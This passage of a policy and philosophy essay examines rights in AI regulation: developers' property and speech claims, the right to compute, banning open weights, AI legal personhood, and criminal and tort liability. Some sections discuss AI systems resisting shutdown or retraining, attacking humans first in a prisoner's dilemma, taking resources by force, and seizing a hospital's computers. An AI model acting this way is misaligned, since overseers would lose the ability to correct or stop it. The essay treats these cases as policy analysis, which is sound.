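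Philosophers also disagree about when, if ever, a right may be overridden. Nozick held that rights constrain what anyone may do, however good the results, so you may not kill one innocent person to prevent five murders. He left open whether a right could be overridden to avert "catastrophic moral horror", an exception that might matter a great deal for AI.

Joseph Raz, an Israeli philosopher of law, based rights on interests instead. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he held that a person has a right when one of their interests is important enough to put others under a duty. Other people's interests can add to that importance. For example, journalists may have a right to protect their sources mainly because the public benefits from what the sources reveal.

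On a third account, rights are defeasible, meaning that strong enough reasons can outweigh them. Feinberg imagined a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. The hiker does nothing wrong, but most people think he should pay for the furniture. That suggests the owner's right still existed even though the hiker's need outweighed it. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson would say that the hiker infringed the right without violating it.

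### Property in models and computers

The moral argument for a developer's property rights goes back to the English philosopher John Locke, who thought that people come to own things by working on them. A developer buys the chips, pays the engineers and produces the model's weights. If the state forbids the developer to run the model, the state takes control of something the developer made.

Ownership never covers every use, which limits the force of this argument against safety rules. Nozick, a strong defender of property, observed that owning a knife does not entitle you to leave it in someone else's chest. A developer's property right is a good objection to theft or confiscation, but a weak one to a rule against running a model in a way that endangers others. Locke's argument also raises an awkward question about who did the work, because developers train their models on the writing and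 art of millions of people, most of whom received nothing.

The main current lawsuit concerns trade secrets. A California law, AB 2013, has required developers since January 2026 to publish summaries of their training data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it. Its first objection was that the state was taking its trade secrets without compensation, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. In March, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend the law, saying that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The company argues that rivals could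 learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources.

xAI's worry is reasonable, since a secret loses its value once everyone knows it. But the US Constitution lets the government take property for public use if it pays. Even if xAI showed that the law took its secrets, it might have a claim to money rather than a veto. The same limit applies to the moral argument: if the public badly needs to know what went into a model, the developer may deserve compensation, as the cabin owner does, without being entitled to keep the secret.

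### Speech in code, weights and safety reports

People defend free speech because speakers have an interest in expressing their thoughts and audiences have an interest in hearing them. Many people also distrust officials to judge what others may say, so they defend even speech they consider worthless.

American courts apply different tests to different laws under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the main ones. A law that singles out speech for its content usually faces strict scrutiny. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive this test. Laws restricting commercial speech, such as advertising, face intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest and restrict no more speech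 than necessary. Under an even easier test, courts often uphold requirements to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product.

Disclosure requirements are the least restrictive kind of AI regulation, but they raise a free speech problem because the state is telling a company what to say. Judge Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny to California's AB 2013 and thought xAI might still win its free speech claim later. The Ninth Circuit had already blocked another California law, which made online companies report on risks their products posed to children, because it required them to give opinions. A developer could object on the same ground to a law that requires it to assess the catastrophic risk of its models. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, such as where the training data came from, rather than judgments. Such a law would be easier to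 defend in court, but the public would learn less about catastrophic risk without an assessment of the danger.

Computer code has some claim to be speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, but the US government classified it as a weapon that required an export license. Two courts sided with him because programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that the case never became binding precedent. They expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write to train models, but not the weights. A model can have a trillion weights, and people don't discuss ideas by reading them individually, so weights are closer to object code, the version of a program that only a machine reads.

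A critic can answer that the purpose of these numbers is to produce language, so the functional part of a language model can't easily be separated from the expressive part. A printing press communicates nothing by itself, but a government that banned presses would be attacking speech. Some restrictions on weights can therefore still be challenged even if weights are classified as machinery. The classification makes the reason for a restriction more important, since seizing presses to silence critics is very different from closing a print shop that is a fire hazard.

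### Whether a model's output is anyone's speech

In 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge wrote that the chatbot company Character.AI had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI behind most chatbots.) TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls this conclusion contrary to law and logic. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. A similar dispute continues in a suit against OpenAI by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has asked a federal court to reject the company's free speech defense.

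The legal scholar Peter Salib, whose defense of liberal institutions came up earlier, has made the most detailed argument against treating model outputs as speech. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. An output is protected speech only if someone with speech rights communicates through it.
2. Under current American law, an AI system has no speech rights.
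3. The developer does not communicate through the model's outputs.
4. The user does not communicate through them either.
5. A company's speech rights derive from those of its human members, so the company adds no further speaker.
6. Therefore, a model's outputs are nobody's protected speech.

Salib supports premise 3 by contrasting a language model with a video game. A game's designers can use it to tell a story, whereas a language model's developers want it to be able to say almost anything, including things they have never thought about or would reject. They don't write the weights by hand or know in advance what the model will answer. Salib compares them to parents, who raise a child but don't speak through her. As for premise 4, someone who asks a question wants an answer she doesn't already have, so the answer is no more her speech than a friend's reply would be.

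Salib thinks this matters in practice because a law against models that explain how to make a pandemic virus would probably face strict scrutiny if outputs were protected speech. Some narrow rules might survive, but legislators would have to write them to satisfy judges rather than to prevent disasters.

Several critics reject premise 3. The Cato Institute (2026) cites *Hurley*, a 1995 Supreme Court case about a Boston parade, in which the Court said that a speaker needs no "particularized message" and may combine many voices. An article in Lawfare compares developers to publishers, who set the direction of a newspaper without writing every story. The comparison works for editorial decisions, such as training a model to be skeptical of astrology or evenhanded about elections. It is much less convincing for a step-by-step answer about growing a virus, which the developer never saw and would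 have tried to prevent. Developers' speech claim is therefore strongest against laws that dictate a model's opinions and weak against laws about dangerous abilities.

Premise 4 is also too strong for some uses. A man who asks a model to turn his notes into a letter to his senator, reads the result and signs it has expressed himself, even if the model chose most of the words. Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to deny protection just because a tool is unpredictable. Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, proposes that courts examine the person's connection to the output in each case, asking, for instance, how far the user's instructions shaped it and whether the system acted independently. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* gives an example that would test this approach. A man tells an AI system to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI",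 and the system chooses the targets, writes thousands of attacks and posts them. He has expressed a wish, but it is hard to call each attack his speech.

The rights of listeners may matter more than those of speakers. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office for communist propaganda from abroad before they could receive it, although the foreign authors had no First Amendment rights. Bassini's *Speech without a Speaker* likewise bases protection for AI output on people's right to receive information. Salib accepts that users have this interest and that models are useful writing tools, but thinks laws that burden listening or tools face easier constitutional tests than laws that burden speakers.

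Salib's view may not give listeners enough protection. Suppose a state forbade chatbots to criticize the governor. On Salib's view, the law would silence no human speaker, yet it would plainly be censorship. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that recognizing AI output as speech is better than letting the government decide what answers AI may give. Salib does say that lawmakers' discretion would have limits, and a court could strike down the law to protect people who wanted to read the criticism. But to do so reliably, the court would have to treat some restrictions on listening as severely as restrictions on speaking. It could still uphold a rule about virus recipes, because that rule's purpose is not to protect officials from criticism.

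The latest appeals court order on outputs does not help answer these questions. Minnesota bans tools that let users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate body parts when the original photo does not show them. xAI challenged the ban as a restriction on speech. A trial judge refused to block it, largely because the company had waited too long to sue, but on October 2, 2026 the Eighth Circuit suspended the law while the appeal continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt has no sympathy for such tools but considers the law far too broad. Someone can agree with him and still think that the people pictured have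 a moral right against those who make the images.

### Freedom of inquiry

Scientists claim a right to investigate what they choose and publish what they find. Mill argued that people can rely on their beliefs only if others are free to challenge them, and research is the most systematic way to challenge them. If a government could stop AI research whenever it feared the results, it could also stop the research that would show that its fears were mistaken.

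But an experiment is also an action that can harm other people. A doctor may not infect people without their consent to learn how a disease spreads, however valuable the knowledge. Similarly, if training a model could endanger the public, a developer has no right to do it just to satisfy curiosity. On this view, freedom of inquiry protects thinking, arguing and publishing, but it protects experiments only while they are reasonably safe for others.

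AI makes this division harder to accept because an idea can itself be dangerous. A published method that cut the cost of training a hundredfold would let many more groups train frontier models, even if its inventor never trained anything. Mark and Scher consider a law that would make some AI research secret, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons research. They conclude that enforcing it would be a prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. According to Mark and Scher, the government had to prove "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

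The closest precedent is a 1979 case about *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. A trial judge blocked publication, reasoning that free speech would not survive a nuclear war. The government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right. Both sides can cite the case, because it shows that an extreme danger can override the right to publish, but also that a ban on publishing ideas may fail once someone else has them.

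Researchers can also choose not to publish dangerous results. Before the United States had a nuclear weapons program, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold results that might help Nazi Germany build a bomb. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. Voluntary secrecy violates nobody's right to publish, but it worked here because the physicists were few and shared an enemy. AI researchers work for competing companies in rival countries, and many of them do not think their results are dangerous.

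### The right to compute

In April 2025 Montana became the first US state to enact a "right to compute". Its Right to Compute Act limits how far state and local governments can restrict people's private ownership or lawful use of "computational resources", a term that covers hardware, software and machine learning. Any restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. This wording comes from the strict scrutiny test in US constitutional law.

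The moral argument for a separate right to use computers is that people now do much of their thinking, writing and business with them, so controlling computers means controlling all of these activities. Such a right can also protect activities that property and speech rights cover poorly, such as training a small model at home that nobody else will use.

The strongest objection to a right to compute is that computation is too broad a category to deserve one level of protection. A student's laptop and a data center training a frontier model both compute, but they pose very different risks to other people. If the right is justified by property and expression, it should be strong where those interests are strong, as with the laptop, and weaker where a company wants to run a dangerous experiment.

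The Act is also less absolute than its title suggests. It lists several compelling interests, including preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes (realistic AI fakes of real people) and stopping nuisances from data centers. It also requires a risk management policy from anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure. A court would very likely count preventing mass death as a compelling interest too, so a dispute over a frontier model in Montana would depend on whether the restriction was necessary. Because the Act protects only "lawful purposes", the state might argue that a new criminal law had taken an activity outside its protection. Congress could still license AI despite this state statute, and a later Montana legislature could repeal it.

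### The duty to protect the public

Rights to life and bodily security require people not to kill or injure one another. Most people think these rights also require the state to protect people. A government that did nothing to stop murderers would be failing its citizens even if no official ever hurt anyone. If a developer's model could help kill people, the state's duty to protect them is a moral reason to intervene, whether or not the developer intends any harm.

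Privacy can also be a reason to limit models, for instance those that reveal personal information from their training data or identify strangers from photographs. But it sometimes counts against safety measures. For example, a developer that screens conversations for signs of bioterrorism must read, or have a machine read, what millions of innocent people write.

Courts disagree about whether people have a legal right to government protection. In *DeShaney* (1989), Wisconsin social workers had repeated warnings that a father was beating his small son but left the boy with him. The father later beat the boy so badly that he had permanent brain damage. The US Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally does not give people a right to protection from private violence. European courts go further. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a group of older Swiss women who said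 that their government was doing too little about climate change.

That court nonetheless left Switzerland a wide choice of methods, and the moral duty to protect leaves a similar choice. A city must protect its residents from fires, but it can choose whether to require sprinklers, ban wooden houses or hire more firefighters. Some effective measures may also be wrong in themselves. The police must protect people from murder, but may not torture a suspect's child to make him talk. So if the state has a duty to protect the public from dangerous models, doing nothing would be wrong, but legislators still have to compare licensing, liability and other measures by how well they work and whose rights they infringe.

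The state's duty to protect life also has a limit. In 1978, Germany's Constitutional Court considered whether a law permitting a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar violated this duty. The court held that a legislature cannot be required to rule out every danger with absolute certainty, because requiring this would forbid nearly any use of technology. Citizens have to accept the risk that remains once the possibility of disaster is practically excluded. The principle fits AI well, but it helps developers only if someone can show that a model's remaining risk is that small.

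### Forbidding the publication of weights

A law against publishing a model's weights brings most of these rights into conflict. Suppose a developer wants to release an open-weight model that is unusually good at biology. A million people would download it. Ten of them would each try to release a deadly virus, and the rest would use the model lawfully. The model would raise each attempt's chance of killing 10,000 people from 0.1% with existing tools to 1%. Publication would cause 900 more deaths on average (10 × 0.9% × 10,000).

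The developer could instead offer the model through a screened online service. But some medical researchers need to alter the weights, or are not allowed to send patients' records to an outside company. Suppose that publishing the weights would let these researchers save 300 people they could not save using the service, and that Congress forbids publication.

On Nozick's account, the answer depends on whether publication violates anyone's rights. If it doesn't, Congress may not use force against the developer and 999,990 innocent users because of what ten criminals might do. If it does, Congress may forbid publication, although those who gain security may owe compensation to people the ban seriously disadvantages. The numbers matter very little in either case, yet we seem to need them to decide whether the risk is serious enough to violate a right. An average of 900 deaths also isn't obviously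 the "catastrophic moral horror" that Nozick allowed might justify violating rights.

Spread over eight billion people, 900 deaths is a risk of about one in nine million for each person. On Raz's account, no individual's interest in avoiding so small a risk seems weighty enough to give a developer a duty not to publish, since people accept larger risks from traffic. But Raz also believed in collective rights, which rest on the interests of many people taken together, and the public might have such a right against publication. The developer's own interest in publishing is modest, because it could still sell access. The interests of users and patients add weight to that interest, as the public's interest adds weight to the interests of journalists.

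If rights can be overridden, the developer, its users and the public may all have real claims, and we need a way to decide which should prevail. Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries use a four-step proportionality test.

**Legitimate aim.** The law must pursue a purpose that can justify restricting a right, such as preventing mass murder. Protecting large developers from free competitors would not justify a restriction, so a court should look at whether the law's terms fit its stated purpose.

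**Suitability** requires the law to help achieve its aim. If a similar open-weight model were already available and gave each attempt a 0.9% chance of success, the ban would prevent only 100 deaths on average instead of 900. The ban would still pass this step, which requires only some benefit. It would fail if foreign developers were certain to publish an equally capable model the same day.

**Necessity.** A ban on publishing the model is necessary only if no milder measure would achieve its aim equally well. Liability would not, because a lawsuit cannot bring back the dead or recall copies of the model. The ban would be unnecessary if the developer could remove the dangerous biological knowledge from the model and tests showed that users could not restore it. Screening DNA orders is a harder case. If screening cut every attempt's chance of success by 80%, with or without the new model, publication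 would cause 180 extra deaths instead of 900. A ban would still prevent those 180, so strictly speaking it would remain necessary.

**Balance.** The good the law does must be worth the harm to the rights it restricts. If there is no DNA screening and no similar model is available, the ban prevents 900 deaths and leads to 300, so it seems justified. It prevents fewer deaths than it leads to if a similar model is already available (100 against 300) or if DNA screening is good (180 against 300). These comparisons treat all deaths alike. Someone who thinks the state has a stronger duty to prevent killings than to speed up cures might accept the ban even with good screening. The lost freedom of the developer and its users also counts against the ban, whatever its effect on lives.

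Lawmakers can use the test to improve a law as well as to approve or reject it. Congress could give vetted medical researchers the weights under strict security, which would save many of the 300 lives. It could also have the ban end once comparable weights are public. If the ban is right only because the public's claims outweigh the others, the people it leaves worse off have a claim to such changes.

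American courts would ask similar questions in different terms. If they treated the ban as a restriction on the content of speech, it would have to survive strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think it might, because in 2010 the Supreme Court let Congress forbid training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring the government to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher expect the argument to work better for biological weapons than for loss of control, which some judges may find too speculative.

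Mark and Scher explain that a license for speech normally requires clear standards, a prompt decision and access to a court, and that the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. MONITOR's licensing rules put that burden on the developer. If a court decided that publishing weights is speech and that the safety tests depend on its content, it might well strike down that part of the bill. A court that regarded the tests as rules about what a model can do, whatever ideas it expresses, might not require these safeguards.

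### Whether AI systems could have rights

If a regulator shuts down a model today, the only rights it might infringe are those of the model's owner and users. On Joseph Raz's account of rights, a model could have moral rights only if it had interests, and philosophers disagree about whether any AI system does. It would be easier to give a model legal rights, since corporations have them without having feelings.

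In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for giving future AI systems some legal rights in order to protect people. They have in mind systems that match human abilities, make long-term plans and have goals their makers did not intend. The owner of such a system would want to switch it off or retrain it, and the system would have reason to resist. Each side would then do best to disable the other first.

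Some invented payoffs illustrate the problem. If humans and the AI leave each other alone, each side gets 3. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both attack and get 1, although both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

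Salib and Goldstein doubt that a legal right not to be shut down would keep humans and AI systems from attacking each other. Such a right benefits the AI mainly at the expense of humans, and humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more powerful. They would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then sell people a cancer treatment, for example, in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Both sides gain from each trade, so in a simple model, years of peaceful trade might be worth 10 to each, while attacking a peaceful partner would yield only 4. Neither side would then want to attack first if it expected the other to stay peaceful. Each would still do better to attack if it expected the other to, so trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it.

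Harsimony (2026), in *Personhood for digital minds is good*, supports the same rights and liability for the harm AI systems cause. Harsimony would postpone the right to vote, partly because an AI could copy itself to gain votes. One objection is that some independent AI systems would be malicious. Harsimony answers that there would be more good ones, and that defense is generally easier than attack, whereas Huemer believes attack is generally easier.

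A more serious objection is that humans may eventually have too little to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply with the economic idea of comparative advantage. Even if AI systems did every job better than people, they might still gain by leaving some jobs to people and doing more valuable work themselves. This is a good reason to expect an AI to gain more from trading with humans than from ignoring them, but it does not show that trade is better for the AI than taking their land and power stations by force. An AI that could safely take them might find the human workers worth less than the resources they use.

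The rights might also make it harder to stop a dangerous system. An AI that owned property could pay for lawyers, lobbyists and computers outside its developer's control. But if a regulator could delete the AI at any time, the AI would have little reason to rely on its contracts. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal would not solve every problem and that AI systems would also need legal duties. Because their case for these rights rests on human safety, it gives a regulator no reason to respect them when doing so would put people in greater danger. An AI with morally important interests would have a claim to rights that did not depend on its usefulness to people, though the public's right to life could still outweigh that claim.

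## Punishment and liability for dangerous AI development

A legislature that limits frontier AI must also decide what happens to people who break the limits, and to developers who broke no rule but whose models hurt someone. It can punish them, make them compensate the victims, or take away their means of doing further harm. Suppose a drunk driver hits a cyclist. A judge may imprison him as punishment, his insurer may compensate the cyclist, and officials may cancel his license to prevent another crash. If he had instead blacked out from an illness he didn't know about, he would deserve no punishment. Officials would still have good reason to cancel his license, and it might still be fairer for him than for the cyclist to bear the cost of the crash.

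Punishment is the hardest of these to justify, because it condemns people as well as imposing a burden on them. Feinberg argued in 1965 that this condemnation separates punishment from mere penalties, such as parking tickets. A long prison sentence is punishment under any theory, but the daily civil penalty in the July version of FRONTIER for failing to publish a safety plan is closer to a parking ticket, although the amount is much larger.

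### Four justifications of punishment

Retributivists, most famously Immanuel Kant, think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to what they did, whether or not this benefits anyone. To punish an AI executive on this ground, a court must find that she did wrong and was culpable, meaning that she intended the wrong, knew of the danger or should have known of it. The sentence must also be no harsher than she deserves. An executive who hid alarming test results could deserve punishment, but an engineer who followed the best available methods and was unlucky could not.

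Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought all suffering was bad, so he accepted punishment only where it prevents something worse, mainly by deterring other people. Deterrence works on people who know the rule, can obey it and expect to lose more than they gain by breaking it. If a secret training run would earn a company $10 billion, and the company thinks inspectors have a 50% chance of discovering it, only a fine above $20 billion will deter it. Deterrence alone could justify punishing an innocent scapegoat, so many philosophers add that the state may punish only the guilty.

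A developer that expects superintelligence to make it more powerful than any court has no reason to fear punishment after it succeeds. The law can deter such a developer only by punishing earlier steps in development.

Incapacitation means stopping offenders from offending again, for instance by jailing them. Justifying it requires reason to expect another offense and to think that removing the offender would reduce the total danger. Jailing a serial burglar usually reduces the danger, but jailing an engineer may not if a rival can hire someone with the same skills. Similarly, dissolving a company achieves little if a competitor buys its model weights.

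On the expressive view, a court that convicts an offender publicly declares that the act was wrong and that the people it put at risk matter. For this to work, the act must actually have been wrong, and the public must understand the rule against it. The view also doesn't settle why a sentence should be long, since a court could condemn a developer just as clearly with a short one.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

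Senator Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Representative Greg Casar (D-TX) introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) in September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban building or deploying superintelligence, which it defines as a system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or that would be able to destroy humanity or strip it of power by its own planning. Developers would also have to stop work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

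The bill also bans systems that are not superintelligent but show a "precursor" trait. Del Schlangen explains in Reason that the bill defines such a trait as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. No one may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of the six, and the ban on deployment covers use inside the developer's own company.

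People who break these rules could in some cases go to prison for up to 20 years, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar.

The sponsors' main argument is that AI companies' leaders admit they may lose control of their products. Sanders told reporters that if so, it is irresponsible to let the companies make those products more advanced. Stan quotes him comparing AI development to a car racing toward a cliff, whose driver should brake rather than ease off the gas. Casar added that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's tolerance for risk. Some of the companies' employees agree. Cappelletti quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports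 the bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong".

This argument for prevention would support a pause even if every developer were blameless, but justifying prison requires a further argument. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, accuses "AI oligarchs" of building machines that humans cannot control. Its tone suggests that the sponsors see prison as a way to express condemnation. A better argument is that fines alone would deter too little. A company that hopes to earn trillions from superintelligence may treat a fine as a business cost borne by shareholders, whereas its chief executive would have to serve a prison sentence personally.

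### Whether creating a danger deserves prison

Schlangen's general objection in Reason is that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. The same objection would count against drunk-driving laws, so the harder question is how severely the state may punish someone whose risk-taking hurt nobody.

Imagine two developers that release equally dangerous models after equally careless tests. One model helps a terrorist kill thousands of people, while the other never harms anyone. If people deserve punishment for their choices, the two developers deserve the same punishment, because only luck separates them. But many people feel that the developer whose model helped the terrorist deserves more, and courts usually sentence that way. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck. Both views allow some punishment for the lucky developer, but only the view based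 on choices would allow it to be as severe as the other developer's.

American criminal law treats endangerment fairly mildly. Under the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many states have drawn on, recklessly putting another person in danger of death is a misdemeanor with a maximum sentence of one year. Sanders and Casar would allow 20 years. They could defend the longer sentence by arguing that a developer may endanger everyone, rather than the handful of people an ordinary offender endangers.

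But desert also depends on what the offender believed. Some developers think their models will save far more lives than they risk. If they are wrong, they still deserve less blame than a man who drives drunk to avoid the trouble of calling a taxi. Sincerity is only a partial excuse, though. We blame a drunk driver who sincerely believes he drives well after six beers, because he had every reason to know better. How much reason a developer has to know better depends on the evidence available to it, and experts who have seen the same evidence disagree about the danger.

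The bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, people act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. This standard could discourage developers from testing their models and publishing honest estimates of the dangers, because prosecutors could use those estimates as evidence that a developer knew of the risk. A developer that avoided testing could claim ignorance. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it is hard to prove. Congress could reduce the problem by making failure to test a separate offense and by barring prosecutors from using voluntary safety reports as evidence.

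### Whether developers could tell what the law forbids

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that rules must be clear and possible to obey to guide anyone. Deterrence fails without these qualities, because people can't avoid an offense they can't identify. Retribution fails too, since someone who made a reasonable effort to obey and guessed wrong hardly deserves prison.

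The precursor rule does badly on both counts. Schlangen notes in Reason that the bill's sponsors said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another trait the bill lists. If they are right, the bill would outlaw models that frontier developers already have. Evidence from the companies supports the sponsors' description. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Cotra (2026) thinks AI has already sped up Anthropic's progress enough to cross the company's own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

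Other traits cover even more. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie, so it arguably has the capacity to deceive humans. The bill forbids possession as well as development, so a student who has downloaded an open-weight model might be breaking the law, although prosecutors would have to show that she was at least reckless about it. A court would probably look for a narrower reading, especially since Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and since granting charters for advanced AI would have little point if the precursor rule prohibited nearly all of it. But a developer facing 20 years in prison should not have to guess which reading a court will choose.

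The definition of superintelligence has a similar weakness. Whether a system beats humans at "most" cognitive tasks depends on how one counts tasks. If translating from each of 7,000 languages is a separate task, a good translation program goes much of the way toward meeting the definition. The earlier summary by Sanders and Casar was broader still, because it included systems that only match human performance and those that someone could "easily" modify to do so.

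A defender of the bill can reply that many criminal statutes use vague words such as "reckless", and that precise definitions invite evasion. A law that covered only models above a certain test score would tempt developers to train models that score just below it. But vague words such as "careless" work in traffic law because drivers share a rough idea of careful driving, and there is not yet a shared idea of what it means to "greatly accelerate" AI research.

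Congress could address most of these objections while keeping the ban. The new department could publish tests for each trait and order a developer in writing to stop when a model reached the limit. Only people who continued after receiving the order would face prison, and they could hardly claim they hadn't understood it. A dangerous training run might finish before the order arrived, so the department would also need the power to halt a project immediately while it investigated. Because this halt is preventive, it requires no proof of guilt.

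### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Sanders and Casar describe the 20-year maximum as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* says Sanders wants superintelligence to be "as radioactive as enriched uranium". Few people think the police should wait for a private nuclear bomb to explode before arresting its owner, so the comparison does support one part of the sponsors' case, that a great enough danger can justify severe punishment even when it has hurt no one.

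Developing AI differs from building a nuclear bomb in what the builder knows and in whether the product has legitimate uses. People who build a nuclear bomb know what they are building, and physicists agree about what it would do to a city. AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. A private person also has no legitimate use for a nuclear bomb, whereas Casar himself hopes that AI will bring "medical breakthroughs". The comparison therefore fits a developer that sets out to build a system able to overpower humanity, or that continues after tests show that its system could do so. It fits much less well when a company's model turns out to be good at AI research.

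A nuclear power station is a closer match for most frontier models, because it is useful, dangerous and licensed. American law does not rely mainly on prison to keep power stations safe. Operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these would provide roughly $16 billion, and the law caps what operators owe beyond that.

### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

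Making companies pay for harm also deters them, because a developer that must pay for every injury has a financial reason to prevent it. A court can order payment without finding that anyone deserves condemnation. But a developer cannot pay more than it has. Dean Ball imagines an AI company worth $800 billion whose model causes $5 trillion in damage. Even if the court took everything, the victims would receive 16 cents on the dollar and bear the other $4.2 trillion themselves.

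The prospect of insolvency also weakens a company's incentive to take precautions. Suppose a safety measure would cost $20 billion and reduce the chance of the $5 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The measure is worth $50 billion to society on average, but only $8 billion to the company, which can lose no more than its $800 billion. A company interested only in profit would not buy it. Nor would it spend anything to reduce a possible $5 trillion disaster to a $1 trillion one, since either would bankrupt it.

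Criminal punishment can partly fill this gap, because executives who risk prison cannot escape it by letting their company go bankrupt. But no one can be tried or sued after a disaster that kills everyone, so the law has to change developers' incentives beforehand, perhaps by charging them for the risk in advance, as Nate Soares suggested, or by making them pay more for smaller accidents.

### Charging developers for near misses

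In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, a sum beyond compensation, when an accident does limited harm but shows that something much worse could have happened. For example, a model might take over a hospital's computers while pursuing a goal nobody gave it, and do a few million dollars of damage before engineers stop it. Ordinary compensation would cover only the harm to the hospital. Weil would have the court add a sum to reflect the catastrophe that the developer risked and could never have paid for.

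If p is the chance of catastrophe, L the size of the loss and q the chance that the same danger shows itself in a near miss that reaches a court, the punitive damages for each near miss should be

(p × L) / q

Suppose a model has a 0.01% chance of causing a $100 trillion loss, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. If the chance of a near miss is 1%, a court must charge the developer $1 trillion for one so that the developer's expected payment is also $10 billion. A developer that knows this will spend up to $5 billion on a safeguard that halves the danger, provided that courts would then charge it half as much.

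This result brings back the problem of insolvency. Ball's company could not pay $1 trillion, so a 1% chance of owing that much costs it only $8 billion on average. If the danger were ten times greater and the court charged $10 trillion, the company's expected cost would still be $8 billion, so it would have no extra reason to be careful. Weil therefore wants the law to require insurance. An insurer that must pay the $1 trillion will charge around $10 billion for cover, plus its costs and profit, and will check the developer's safeguards before setting the price.

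But the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, held less than $1 trillion of capital in 2025. If nobody will sell the cover, requiring developers to buy it amounts to a ban. Courts could reduce the damages for each incident by also awarding them for less serious incidents. If the chance of an incident that led to damages were 20% instead of 1%, the damages for each would fall from $1 trillion to $50 billion. This works only if the less serious incidents are good evidence of the larger danger, and many would not be.

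The estimates are also very uncertain. A jury that thought the chance of catastrophe was 0.1% would set the damages at $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion. And developers can pay less by hiding near misses instead of preventing disasters. A company that concealed nine out of ten incidents would reduce its expected payment from $10 billion to $1 billion without making anyone safer. Weil's scheme therefore needs a duty to report incidents, with penalties for concealment that exceed what a developer would save by it.

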